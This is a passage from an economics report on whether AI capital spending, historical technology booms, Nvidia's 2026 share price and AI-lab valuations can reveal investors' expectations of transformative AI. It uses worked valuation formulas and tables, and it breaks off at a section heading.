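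Even a successful boom does not justify its prices, because q is the same in both states in the long run. The economy ends up with more capital, but that capital is no more expensive. During the boom, owners also earn less than they expected and cut their consumption to pay for construction. Workers do better, since their wages never fall below the starting level, even in a failed boom. Wages are higher in the high-capital state, although workers' share of total income is smaller.

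The model makes the unusual prediction that interest rates rise during the boom and then end up lower than before it began. They rise because investors who expect high returns want to invest more than people are saving. Caballero reads Andrews and Farboodi's finding that long-term yields fell around major AI model releases as consistent with the lower final rate. This is weak support, because the model could fit either a rise or a fall in yields. A stronger test would be whether expected interest rates rise for the next few years and fall for the distant future.

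The theory shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is, and Caballero chose the numbers behind its graphs for illustration. All investors in the model share the same belief, so it doesn't cover optimists outbidding doubters. It may also underestimate how hard it is to pass the threshold in time, because AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. If a quarter of it is lost each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, less than a third remains after four years without new spending.

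The January version of Caballero's paper treats high valuations as rational and self-fulfilling, so they are correct as long as confidence lasts. In the July revision, investors are temporarily too optimistic. Prices can cause investment in both versions, but an analyst can treat a boom-time price as an accurate forecast only in the first.

### What the spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from capital spending to the growth that would justify it. They assume companies would not knowingly invest at a loss and calculate how much more productive AI must have become for the planned spending to break even.

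Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If this only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they had $620 billion of it. A rise in productivity by a factor of m makes them want m times as much capital. In the first year they have to buy m − 0.75 times the original stock, because three-quarters of it is still there. Over the next three years they have to replace a quarter of the larger stock each year. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so

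620 × (1.75m − 0.75) = 2,452

and m is about 2.7. The total includes $1,090 billion for 2027, which is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, as none of the companies had given formal guidance for that year. If they instead spend the same in 2027 as in 2026, m is still about 2.4.

A productivity gain of this size in a small part of the economy adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. The paper's much higher figures come from assuming a 50% chance of another such gain in each of 2029 and 2030.

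| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average per year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3% |

Wachter and Wachter call the last two rows "transformative" and "singularity", though even 8.3% a year is far below 30%. They chose the 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, and did not infer it from anyone's spending. The data therefore support the first row much better than the other two.

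For the years after 2030, the forecast uses the stock market to estimate a 4% annual chance of a further jump in productivity. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1.1% of share prices. If shareholders require an 8% return, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% annual chance of multiplying productivity by 2.7 gives roughly that growth. This step brings share prices back into the forecast, but optimists' influence on them matters little. If optimists had raised the whole market by 10%, removing their effect would change the 4% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The required return matters far more, because lowering it from 8% to 6% reduces the estimate to about 3%.

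Dividends are also only part of what companies pay shareholders. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its October quarter, only about $6 billion of it as dividends. It spent the rest buying back its own shares, which raises future dividends per share even if the business doesn't grow. So the 7% probably overstates the growth the market expects.

The paper's results on interest rates are also modest. With fairly standard risk aversion, the risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point, even in an economy that AI has come to dominate. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points, because they don't know when, or whether, the next jump will come.

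### Whose expectations these are

The 2.7 figure reflects what managers appear to believe, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. It does not show that productivity has risen, and managers may be as mistaken as they were in earlier booms. They may also be investing too little out of caution, in which case they believe in a larger jump in productivity than the calculation suggests.

Competition can make companies' spending look more optimistic than the companies are. If each company expects to win most of the market, together they will build more than the market can use. Wachter and Wachter therefore calculate the productivity gain needed to justify each company's own spending if it were the only survivor. The required gains range from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even a company that expects to win needs a large gain to justify its spending.

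A Bank for International Settlements model finds a bigger effect. It estimates that competition for early scale has pushed AI investment to between 1.5 and 3 times the efficient level, according to Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a Macro Force*. If the $2,452 billion is too high by the same factors, the implied productivity gain drops from 2.7 to between about 1.9 and 1.2. This comparison is rough, because what is efficient for society differs from what is profitable for a company. But it shows that the same spending could reflect a belief that AI will improve enormously or little more than a fear of losing to rivals.

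The five companies' plans are also not independent opinions. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's 2027 figure partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips. Amazon's managers may have no firm view on transformative AI and may just be building what two large customers have ordered. Those customers rely on investors. An analyst who counts a lab's funding, its cloud contract and its supplier's capital spending as three signs of optimism may be counting the same belief three times.

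*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) proposes a test for this problem but does not yet apply it. It suggests that the risk of a bubble is higher where companies justify AI spending by expected demand from customers whose own revenue depends on more AI spending elsewhere. By this test, a data center that serves hospitals is better evidence of demand than one that serves a lab whose customers are AI start-ups.

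### When spending brings the technology forward

Optimists' spending can inflate a forecast, but it also pays for chips, power and research that may make the forecast more accurate by making transformative AI more likely. Suppose a well-informed observer would put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 10% without this spending and at 13% with it. If the spending also raises share prices until they imply 18%, the distortion is the five points between 13% and 18%. An analyst who removed the optimists' entire influence would return to 10%, which is three points too low.

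If extra computing power brings transformative AI forward from 2037 to 2034, it changes whether the technology arrives by 2035 but not whether it arrives by 2050. It may have very little effect on either forecast if a shortage of computing power is not the main cause of delay.

A market-based forecast therefore includes a guess about whether optimists will keep paying. If AI shares fall, labs find it harder to raise money and cloud companies find it harder to borrow, which may delay the technology. The fall would then partly cause the slower progress it appears to predict. Funding is volatile enough for this to matter. According to Minevich's figures, global AI funding fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third, and then Anthropic's listing and private sale raised more in November alone than the whole third-quarter total.

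## How well past technology booms forecast the technology

People who buy shares in a new technology are betting on how widely and how soon it will spread, and on how much of the benefit will go to the companies they invest in. Investors in Britain's railways in the 1840s and in American internet companies in the 1990s were right that the technology would spread, but they expected too much too soon, and most of them badly overestimated their returns.

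### Britain's railway mania

British railway promoters needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so its records show how enthusiasm grew. Parliament authorised 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Spending peaked in 1847, when private investors put about £44 million into railways, compared with a national budget of about £50 million.

These figures come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010), which also works out what investors must have expected. The table compares those expectations with the results, using per-mile figures from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012).

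| | Expected by about 1850 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the network | 20,000–30,000 miles | 6,621 miles in 1850 |
| Annual revenue of all railways | £60 million | £15 million in 1852 |
| Cost per mile of new line | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
| Annual revenue per mile of new line | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |

Promoters were offering £2,000 of revenue a year for every £20,000 spent, or 10% before running costs. A typical new line cost £35,000 a mile and earned £1,250, or 3.6%. Railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that fell from £120 to £20.

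Railway technology did much better than railway shares. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that railways were an honour to the country but "commercially, they are great failures". Britain had about 24,000 miles of railway by the early 1920s, which was within the range that investors had hoped for, but some 70 years late. In 1845 a satirist invented an absurd railway that readers placed in a desolate Scottish valley, and by 1894 two real railways ran through that valley.

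A delay this long can ruin a shareholder who is right about everything else. At a discount rate of 5% a year, £100 due in five years is worth £78 today, while £100 due in 40 years is worth £14. The shareholders of 1845 also had no claim on much of the later revenue, because it came from lines that other people paid to build.

Construction continued for a while after share prices fell, because companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. They invested more in 1850 than in any year before 1845, but Parliament authorised only eight miles of new railway that year. If AI follows the same pattern, a crash would mainly affect data centers still being planned, with little effect on those nearly complete.

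### How irrational the railway investors were

Odlyzko calls the boom a "collective hallucination" that simple arithmetic could have dispelled. Revenue of £60 million would have been ten times the 1845 figure, more than a tenth of the economy, and about as much as the government collected in taxes. Newspapers printed the information needed for this arithmetic, but investors as well educated as Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill ignored it. However, the £60 million is Odlyzko's own reconstruction. Promoters forecast the traffic on their own lines, and hardly anyone asked whether all the forecasts could come true together.

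Investors also had a good reason to ignore the sceptics. An earlier railway boom in the mid-1830s, about half the size, had also ended in a crash, but its promoters had estimated revenue from existing road and canal traffic, and they were very accurate. The lines made money, and within a few years people thought the boom had collapsed too early. The same method failed badly in the 1840s. The railway optimists had earned their credibility by being right about an easier question, as did AI optimists who made money from the demand for chips.

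In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) use Parliament's lists of the first subscribers to new railways to challenge the idea that amateurs drove the boom. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital, while merchants supplied 30.7%. Almost half of the capital came from 3,248 people who invested both early in the boom and near its peak. Railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors, which is evidence against the theory that insiders knowingly exploited the public.

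The second list left out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and neither list shows who bought the shares later. Original subscribers made the largest gains, because prices often jumped when a share began trading. An experienced merchant may therefore have subscribed to resell the shares, without believing the traffic forecasts.

Experienced investors can also share a mistake. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that investors' valuations correctly anticipated changes in dividends over the short term but not further ahead. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. It is also discouraging for anyone who wants to use share prices to forecast AI over the long term, because even competent investors with money at stake predicted only the near future well.

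### The internet and telecom boom

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) traces the claim through the documents in *off-topic*, a mailing list post. According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), traffic was doubling only about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles annually.

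Telecom companies spent on the order of $100 billion on new long-distance fiber networks in the United States. Suppose they built 32 times as much capacity as customers needed. At the rumoured rate of growth, traffic would have filled it in 500 days. At the actual rate, filling it would have taken five years, and the companies would have had to pay interest on their debts throughout. In *Internet growth myths*, a talk from his time at AT&T Labs, Odlyzko warned that the glut would take a long time to absorb. Coffman and Odlyzko date the telecom crash of 2000 to when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic.

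Even a correct traffic forecast did not guarantee a profit. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, planned for traffic to double each year, and it did. But the company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get cable, ships and permits. Many rivals got them, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Meanwhile, the internet kept spreading. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) cites counts of web servers that rose from 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001 and 65 million in mid-2005. The crash in share prices was therefore a poor guide to the technology's spread, although these counts don't measure how much of the fiber was in use.

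In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would look no more important to the economy than the fax machine. The crash seemed to support this view. But American productivity growth, averaged over three years, then rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. The internet was probably not the only cause, but the timing suggests that the crash was a poor guide to the internet's economic importance.

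Some of the eventual profits went to companies whose shares the public could not yet buy. An investor who foresaw the importance of internet search in 1999 could not have bought Google on the stock market, because it did not list until 2004. In 2002 investors still doubted that Google had a workable business.

### What usually follows when an industry's shares double

Famous crashes are a poor guide to how often booms end badly, because people forget the booms that lasted. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2019), Greenwood, Shleifer and You therefore examined every American industry between 1928 and 2012 whose shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points. They used a five-year test to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump.

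In 21 of the 40 cases, or 53%, the industry's shares fell by at least 40% at some point in the following two years. The equivalent figure for any industry at any time was 14%. Of the 15 industries whose shares had risen by at least 150%, 80% had a fall that large.

The average return over the two years after a doubling was nevertheless about zero, because the industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%. The crashes were also hard to time. Shares in the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months after the doubling. A short seller who correctly identified the boom could easily have run out of money before the fall.

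Several features made a crash more likely:

- the shares had become more volatile over the past year
- many companies in the industry had issued new shares
- newer companies had risen more than older ones
- the price rise had accelerated
- the whole stock market was expensive relative to its earnings

Neither heavy trading nor sales growth distinguished the booms that crashed from those that lasted, and sales growth was high in both groups. Outside the United States, industries with faster sales growth later earned lower returns. Rapidly rising revenue is therefore good evidence that customers want the product, but weak evidence that the boom will last.

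Some of the forty cases overlap, so they provide less evidence than forty separate booms would. Computer software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four cases, but all four were part of one boom in the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their tests for this overlap and for the number of features they tried. They also checked 107 cases in 31 other countries. Half of these crashed, compared with a normal rate of 24%, but many belonged to the same worldwide booms.

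The study measures what happened to share prices, but not whether the technologies succeeded. The industries whose shares crashed include cars and electrical equipment around 1929 and software around 2000. Those crashes would have been poor forecasts of the technologies, since use of cars, electricity and software kept growing afterwards.

### How a bubble can appear without irrational investors

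A price can be high because investors are unsure how fast a company will grow, even if their average forecast is modest. Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, published in final form in 2006, build a model on this idea. The standard formula for a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate shows why it works:

price = D / (r − g)

Here D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the growth rate. If D is $1, r is 10% and everyone is sure that g is 5%, the share is worth $20. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth $12.50 in the slow case and $50 in the fast one, so its fair price is about $31, even though expected growth is still 5%.

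An analyst who ignored the uncertainty would infer growth of 6.8% from that price. This forecast would be too high even if investors were not overoptimistic and short selling was not limited. If investors later learned that growth would be exactly 5%, the price would fall by 36%, even though their expectations had been right on average.

Pastor and Veronesi calculate that explaining the Nasdaq's peak requires a high but plausible level of uncertainty. They chose the level that fits the price, so the explanation depends on whether one finds that level plausible. The same level also roughly accounts for the shares' volatility, which gives the explanation some independent support.

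Their 2009 model explains why prices might fall while a technology is succeeding. In the model, a few small companies try a new technology whose benefits nobody knows. At first its failure would barely affect most people's wealth, so investors demand little extra return for the risk. Good results push the shares up, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once that looks likely, a disappointment would hurt everyone at once, so investors demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

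If good news raises expected growth for the $20 share in the earlier example from 5% to 6.5%, the price rises to about $29. If more good news then raises expected growth to 7%, but the required return rises from 10% to 12.5%, the price falls to about $18. The price chart looks like a burst bubble even though all the news about the technology was good.

Investors in the model do not foresee the fall in share prices, because most new technologies are never widely adopted. In the main simulations, the initial chance of widespread adoption is only about 2%. Shares tend to rise and fall in this way for the few technologies that succeed, which historians pick out afterwards. Across all 50,000 simulations, investors earn the returns they expected.

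The Nasdaq data fit this account reasonably well. In 1997 the index tended to move by about 1% when the rest of the market moved by 1%. By mid-2002 it moved by about 2%, as one would expect if the risk of the internet had spread to the whole economy.

The model explains the railway boom less well. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested it on daily British share prices and found little evidence for it. The news in the 1840s was also bad, with building costs overrunning and revenue per mile falling. The same objection applies to the fiber companies, whose investors had just learned that much of the capacity would go unused. Neither model can explain why Palm's share price in 2000 implied a negative value for the rest of 3Com. Rational uncertainty may account for part of the internet boom, but it is not a good general defence of boom-time prices.

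### What a boom or a crash reveals about a technology

Suppose investors see an 80% chance that AI will eventually transform the economy. If it does, they see a 25% chance that this will happen soon enough to enrich today's shareholders. If both happen, they see a 50% chance that a particular company will keep the profits. The chance of the big payoff is then

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 10%

In the 400/80 example, this gives a price of 112. An analyst who read the implied 10% as the chance that AI will ever transform the economy would be 70 percentage points too low. If new competitors then halved the company's chance of keeping the profits, the price would drop to 96 and the implied probability to 5%. The analyst would conclude that investors now thought transformative AI was half as likely, when they had learned only that the company faced more competition.

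Measurements of actual use can help tell these cases apart. Traffic figures contradicted investors' hopes in both the 1840s and the 1990s, well before prices fell. Looking at different kinds of company separately also helps. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubble-like pricing in some areas, such as speculative data-center projects and application companies with thin profits. AI could progress rapidly even if those companies crashed.

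Past booms probably make investors look like better judges of technology than they were, because people mostly study the booms in which the technology succeeded. They are also a weak test of the largest claims about AI. Railways became one of the most important technologies in history, and British railway revenue reached 6% of GDP in 1905, sixty years after the mania. But neither railways nor the internet brought economic growth anywhere near 30% a year, so investors who were right about them had predicted a much smaller change than transformative AI.

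## What chipmaker share prices imply about AI

Investors in railways and internet companies mostly paid for profits those companies had not yet earned. Nvidia already earns enormous profits, so analysts can calculate how much more growth is needed to justify its share price.

### Working backwards from Nvidia's price

Nvidia's shares closed at about $139 on December 4, 2026. *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026) puts them at $139.58 around noon, down 7.3%, and *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a 7.81% fall for the full day. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in the quarter to October 25, or $10.80 a year at that rate, so the price was just under 13 times annual profit. Dividing total profit by profit per share gives about 24.2 billion shares, which made the company worth roughly $3.4 trillion.

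A reverse valuation solves for the profit growth that would justify this price. Suppose profits grow at a rate g for ten years and then at 3% a year forever, and shareholders receive all of them. If shareholders require a yearly return of r, then

price = E × [x + x² + … + x¹⁰ + x¹⁰ × 1.03 / (r − 0.03)], where x = (1 + g) / (1 + r)

and E is current annual profit per share. Ten-year government bonds yielded about 5% in early December, so a required return of 10% or 12% allows for a good deal of risk. The table also includes Nvidia's record price of October 6. The December close was almost 45% lower, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

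| | Price | Price divided by annual profit | Growth needed at 10% | Growth needed at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 4 | $139 | 12.9 | about 1% | 4.7% |
| October 6 | about $250 | 23 | 9% | 13% |

Both rows use the October quarter's profit, which investors did not yet know on October 6. Nvidia's profit had doubled in the previous year, so even 13% growth would be a sharp slowdown.

The October price fits at least two sets of beliefs. An investor who requires a 12% return and has never thought about transformative AI could pay $250 because they expect profits to grow by 13% a year for a decade. Another could expect growth of only 4.7% without transformative AI, which would make the share worth $139, but also see a 10% chance of transformative AI, which would make it worth $1,250 in today's money. The second investor would also pay about $250, since 0.9 × 139 + 0.1 × 1,250 is about 250.

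The December price is even less useful for forecasting transformative AI. An analyst who thinks Nvidia's profits would grow by 10% a year without transformative AI would value the share at about $200, more than the December price. The usual formula would then give a negative probability of transformative AI, but only because the analyst expects more ordinary growth than the market does.

Investors have some reason to expect little growth. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, up from $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But secwatch.observer notes that the quarter has an extra week and that the company expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72%. After forecast operating costs of $11 billion, operating profit per week would be about 2% lower than in the October quarter. Companies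 often forecast cautiously, but this forecast is far below what another doubling would require.

Nvidia's net margin of 56% is unusually high and attracts competitors. If the margin stayed constant, profit growth of 4.7% a year would require revenue to grow at the same rate. If competition gradually cut the margin to 35% over ten years, revenue would have to grow by about 10% a year to produce the same profit growth.

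Assuming that shareholders receive all the profit is generous, because in the October quarter Nvidia paid out only about 43% of it and used other money to buy stakes in customers and secure supplies. If the rest never earned shareholders anything, the December price would require growth of about 17% a year instead of 4.7%. This is an extreme case, since Nvidia's investments are presumably worth something, but it shows how uncertain the calculation is. Nvidia's supply commitments also rose in the quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is more than three years of its cost of sales at the current rate. Managers therefore seem to expect much more growth than the share price requires, though they may regret the commitments if demand falls.

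### Why share prices make poor AI timelines

Chow and colleagues think inferring AI timelines from share prices is futile, partly because a share pays nothing if AI causes extinction. Even if people survive, a government may take the profits, or they may go to a company whose shares the public cannot buy. Companies may also have promised to give away part of an enormous windfall.

Their other objection is that expectations of much faster growth should also raise interest rates. Suppose good news about AI raises the expected growth of Nvidia's profits from 4.7% to 7% a year, but also raises the return investors require from 12% to 14%. Nvidia's share price then falls from $139 to about $131.

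Comparing chip shares with the rest of the market can reduce these problems. A 20% chance of extinction lowers the value of a chipmaker and a grocery chain by the same fifth, so their relative price doesn't change. Higher interest rates also lower both prices. Chip shares also have an advantage over shares in individual AI labs, because chipmakers can profit whichever lab succeeds, even if it is unlisted.

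But interest rates don't cancel out completely. If the required return rises from 8% to 10%, a profit due in five years loses 9% of its present value, and one due in 20 years loses 31%. Share prices therefore fall further for companies whose profits are more distant. Owning chipmaker shares also doesn't fully solve the problem of who keeps the profits, since Amazon and other customers design their own chips.

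The rest of the market is also an awkward baseline because AI companies make up so much of it. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5% on December 4, even though more of its shares rose than fell. The index includes Nvidia, so comparing the two partly compares Nvidia with itself. Nobody knows what the ratio would be if investors thought transformative AI impossible, so even a perfect comparison would be better at detecting changes in their belief than at measuring how strong it is.

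### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also pay a high price for AI shares because they fear AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models this hedging demand in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). In the model, a household that could lose much of its income to AI buys AI shares as partial insurance.

Each year in the model has a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. When one happens, total consumption rises by half, but the household's share of it halves, so the household ends up 25% poorer. Most of the gains go to founders and early investors, whose private shares the household cannot buy. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends also rises, from 15% to 32%. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by only a fifth.

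The household is fairly risk-averse, with a coefficient of 4, which makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much (0.75⁻⁴) after a singularity. AI shares pay most when the household most needs the money, so it is willing to pay more for them in advance.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance it causes extinction | Price divided by dividend, AI shares | Price divided by dividend, other shares | Ratio |
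|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

At a 1% yearly chance, AI shares are twice as expensive relative to their dividends as other shares. Extinction risk reduces the difference, because the insurance AI shares provide is worthless to an investor who does not survive.

Most of the difference comes from the desire for insurance. If the singularity left the household's consumption unchanged, an extra dollar would be worth the same afterwards, and the ratio at a 1% yearly chance would be only about 1.2. An analyst who assumed this would need a yearly chance of about 4% to explain a ratio of 2. Over ten years, a 1% yearly chance adds up to about 10%, and a 4% yearly chance to about a third. The desire for insurance could therefore push a market-based forecast of transformative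 AI to more than three times the true probability, even if every investor had that probability right.

The result depends heavily on the model's numbers. Chen also gives a simple formula that assumes AI shares keep the same price-to-dividend ratio after a singularity. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the formula gives a ratio of about 76. The correct figure is 26.5, because AI companies that already pay a third of all dividends have less room to grow in the next singularity.

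The model also assumes that a typical household sets the price of shares. But rich people own much of the stock market, and many of them depend little on wages. Someone who already owns a lot of AI shares could come out of a singularity richer, and would have no reason to pay extra for insurance. The model also requires that the household cannot buy the private shares that gain most. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 slightly relaxed that constraint, although the company sold only a small part of its stock.

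Chen's evidence from actual prices is thin. It is mainly a chart showing that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and Chen acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of this. Dividends are also a poor measure for Nvidia. Its share price is about 139 times its yearly dividend of $1, compared with about 91 times for the S&P 500 in May. Nvidia's multiple is roughly 1.5 times the index's mainly because the company pays out less than a tenth of its profit as dividends, so the gap is weak evidence for the model.

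AI wrote almost all of the paper. Chen supplied a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests, and AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised the text, mathematics and code. Chen chose the best of five drafts to develop further and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as stated because of a mistake in the outline. The share-price results don't depend on that proposition.

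### What tests for a bubble can show

A more direct approach is to test whether AI shares are in a bubble. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reviews the available methods and describes how to apply them to AI shares. It concludes that profits support the valuations of the largest chipmakers better than those of many AI start-ups, but it bases this conclusion on a review of other evidence.

One of its measures is "residual exuberance", the logarithm of the share price minus the logarithm of the estimated fundamental value. It is positive when the price is above the estimate. The estimate depends on future profit growth, which nobody knows. With a required return of 12%, an analyst who expects no profit growth at Nvidia for ten years would estimate a fundamental value of about $101, which gives a measure of +0.32 and makes the share price look 38% too high. An analyst who expects 10% growth would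 estimate about $200, which gives −0.37 and makes the same price look 31% too low.

Other tests avoid this problem by using only the path of the price. They check whether the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets, a pattern called explosive growth. Such a test can identify when the Nasdaq boom of the 1990s became unusual. But Nvidia's profit doubled in a year, and a share price that merely kept up with it could also look explosive. Because the test doesn't use profit data, it can't show whether the growth of the business is equally unusual.

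Checking customers' finances is probably more informative. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* suggests comparing their AI revenue with the yearly cost of the equipment, including running costs and a return on the money invested. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, needs a 10% return, and pays $10 billion a year to run it. It needs about $40 billion of revenue a year, or $53 billion if better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years. Customers who cannot earn that will eventually buy fewer chips, even if Nvidia's current profits look good. Customers may also have ordered more than they need during a shortage, which would make those profits a less reliable basis for valuation.

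Official assessments are subject to the same uncertainty about customers. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, the economic outcome in a 2026 scenario note from the International Monetary Fund depends on how fast AI spreads, how ready institutions are, financial stability and international coordination. A share price combines investors' guesses about all of these.

### The fall since October 2026

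The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the main index of American-listed chip shares, fell by 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. It had not lost more than 10% in two consecutive months since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Another 6.4% fall on December 4 left it about 36% below its record of June 22, but still 32% above its level at the start of the year, according to figures in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026).

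On November 5 the index lost 12.25%, with double-digit falls for major chipmakers and equipment suppliers, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). In the 400/80 example, a fall of that size takes the price from 112 to about 98 and the implied probability of transformative AI from 10% to 5.7%. The whole fall since the end of September would take the probability below 1%. Well-informed investors seem unlikely to have changed their minds about the future of the economy that much in ten weeks.

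The timing also depends on which shares an analyst uses. The chip index peaked in June and was about 14% lower by the end of September, whereas Nvidia reached its record on October 6. In November, Nvidia lost 25% and Marvell, which makes networking chips for AI, lost 26%, but Broadcom, another major supplier of AI chips, lost less than 1%. If a collapse in belief about AI explained November's falls, Broadcom's shares should have fallen sharply too.

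A scandal at Nvidia can lower its share price without any change in investors' views on AI. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports about personal conduct, and the board brought him back 11 days later. Chip shares jumped on the news of his return and lost most of the gain the next day, according to *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026). On December 4 Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly report and acknowledged a material weakness in its financial controls, though it said this had not caused misstatements in its earlier accounts.

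It probably explains little of the fall on December 4 itself. AMD's shares fell by 8.0% that day and Broadcom's by 7.8%, about as much as Nvidia's. News about OpenAI is a better explanation. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. The shortfall of about $12 billion is less than 3% of Nvidia's annualized revenue for the October quarter, so investors presumably worried that other AI companies would also struggle to pay for their computing power.

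Interest rates cannot explain that day's fall. The ten-year yield dropped from 5.08% to 5.02% after the US government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected them to add about 85,000. A lower yield should have helped companies whose profits are expected far in the future. Most shares outside technology held up well, which suggests investors had become more worried about AI profits than about the economy as a whole.

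### Four explanations for a high price

High chip share prices can result from accurate expectations of transformative AI, optimists whose money gives them too much influence over prices, demand for hedges, or ordinary hopes of profit. Any mixture of these could produce the same price on a given day, so the useful evidence is how prices change and what happens afterwards.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
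|---|---|
| Accurate expectations | Chip shares and long-term interest rates rise together on news of AI progress, and later profits justify the share prices |
| Optimists' excess weight | Prices rise when optimists receive new money and fall when they have to sell, even without news about AI |
| Hedging demand | Chip shares rise on news that AI is replacing workers, and people whose jobs are at risk buy more of them |
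| Ordinary profit hopes | Prices follow orders, margins and customers' revenue, with little response from long-term interest rates |

Later returns can help narrow down the explanations for a high share price. If expectations of transformative AI or of ordinary profits are accurate, buyers should earn a normal return on average. If optimists have pushed the price too high, or households are buying the shares as insurance, buyers should earn less than the shares' risk would otherwise justify. But measuring average returns takes years, and the gains if transformative AI arrived would outweigh all the disappointing returns before it.

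Data on who owns the shares could help distinguish hedging demand from optimists' excess weight. Hedging demand should be strongest among people who depend on wages from jobs that AI could do. Optimists' excess weight would show up as large holdings by a few committed funds and company insiders. The forced sales of July 2026 provide some evidence for this, though other news also moved prices in those weeks.

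Government policy could provide another test. In Chen's model, AI share prices fall if the government promises to compensate people who lose income to AI, because the shares become less valuable as insurance. The test would be cleanest if the money didn't come from a tax on AI companies, since that tax would lower their share prices under the other explanations too.

The events of December 4 are weak evidence against hedging demand. Shares that insure workers against AI should rise when workers lose their jobs to it, but chip shares fell on the same day that payrolls unexpectedly shrank. However, nobody has shown that AI caused the drop in payrolls, and the bad news about OpenAI could easily have outweighed any demand for insurance.

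Expectations of ordinary profits best explain the late-2026 evidence. Chip shares fell sharply on a report of flat revenue at one large customer, and by then profit growth of only about 1% to 5% a year was enough to justify Nvidia's share price. Some of its buyers surely expect transformative AI, but the $139 price included little extra for that possibility. Other investors may still think $139 is too high because they expect Nvidia's profits to shrink once the build-out slows.

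## What AI-lab valuations imply about AI

Until November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange, so they had no share price that, like Nvidia's, updated constantly while the market was open. Their quoted valuations came from private deals months apart, in which a few investors negotiated a price for a small stake.

If an investor pays $10 billion for 2% of a lab, newspapers report that the lab is worth

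$10 billion / 0.02 = $500 billion

When an investor pays a lab $10 billion for a 2% stake, the deal values the lab at $500 billion, but nobody has offered that price for the other 98%. The $500 billion also includes the investor's $10 billion, which the lab now holds, so the deal values the existing business at $490 billion.

### Why a headline valuation can mislead

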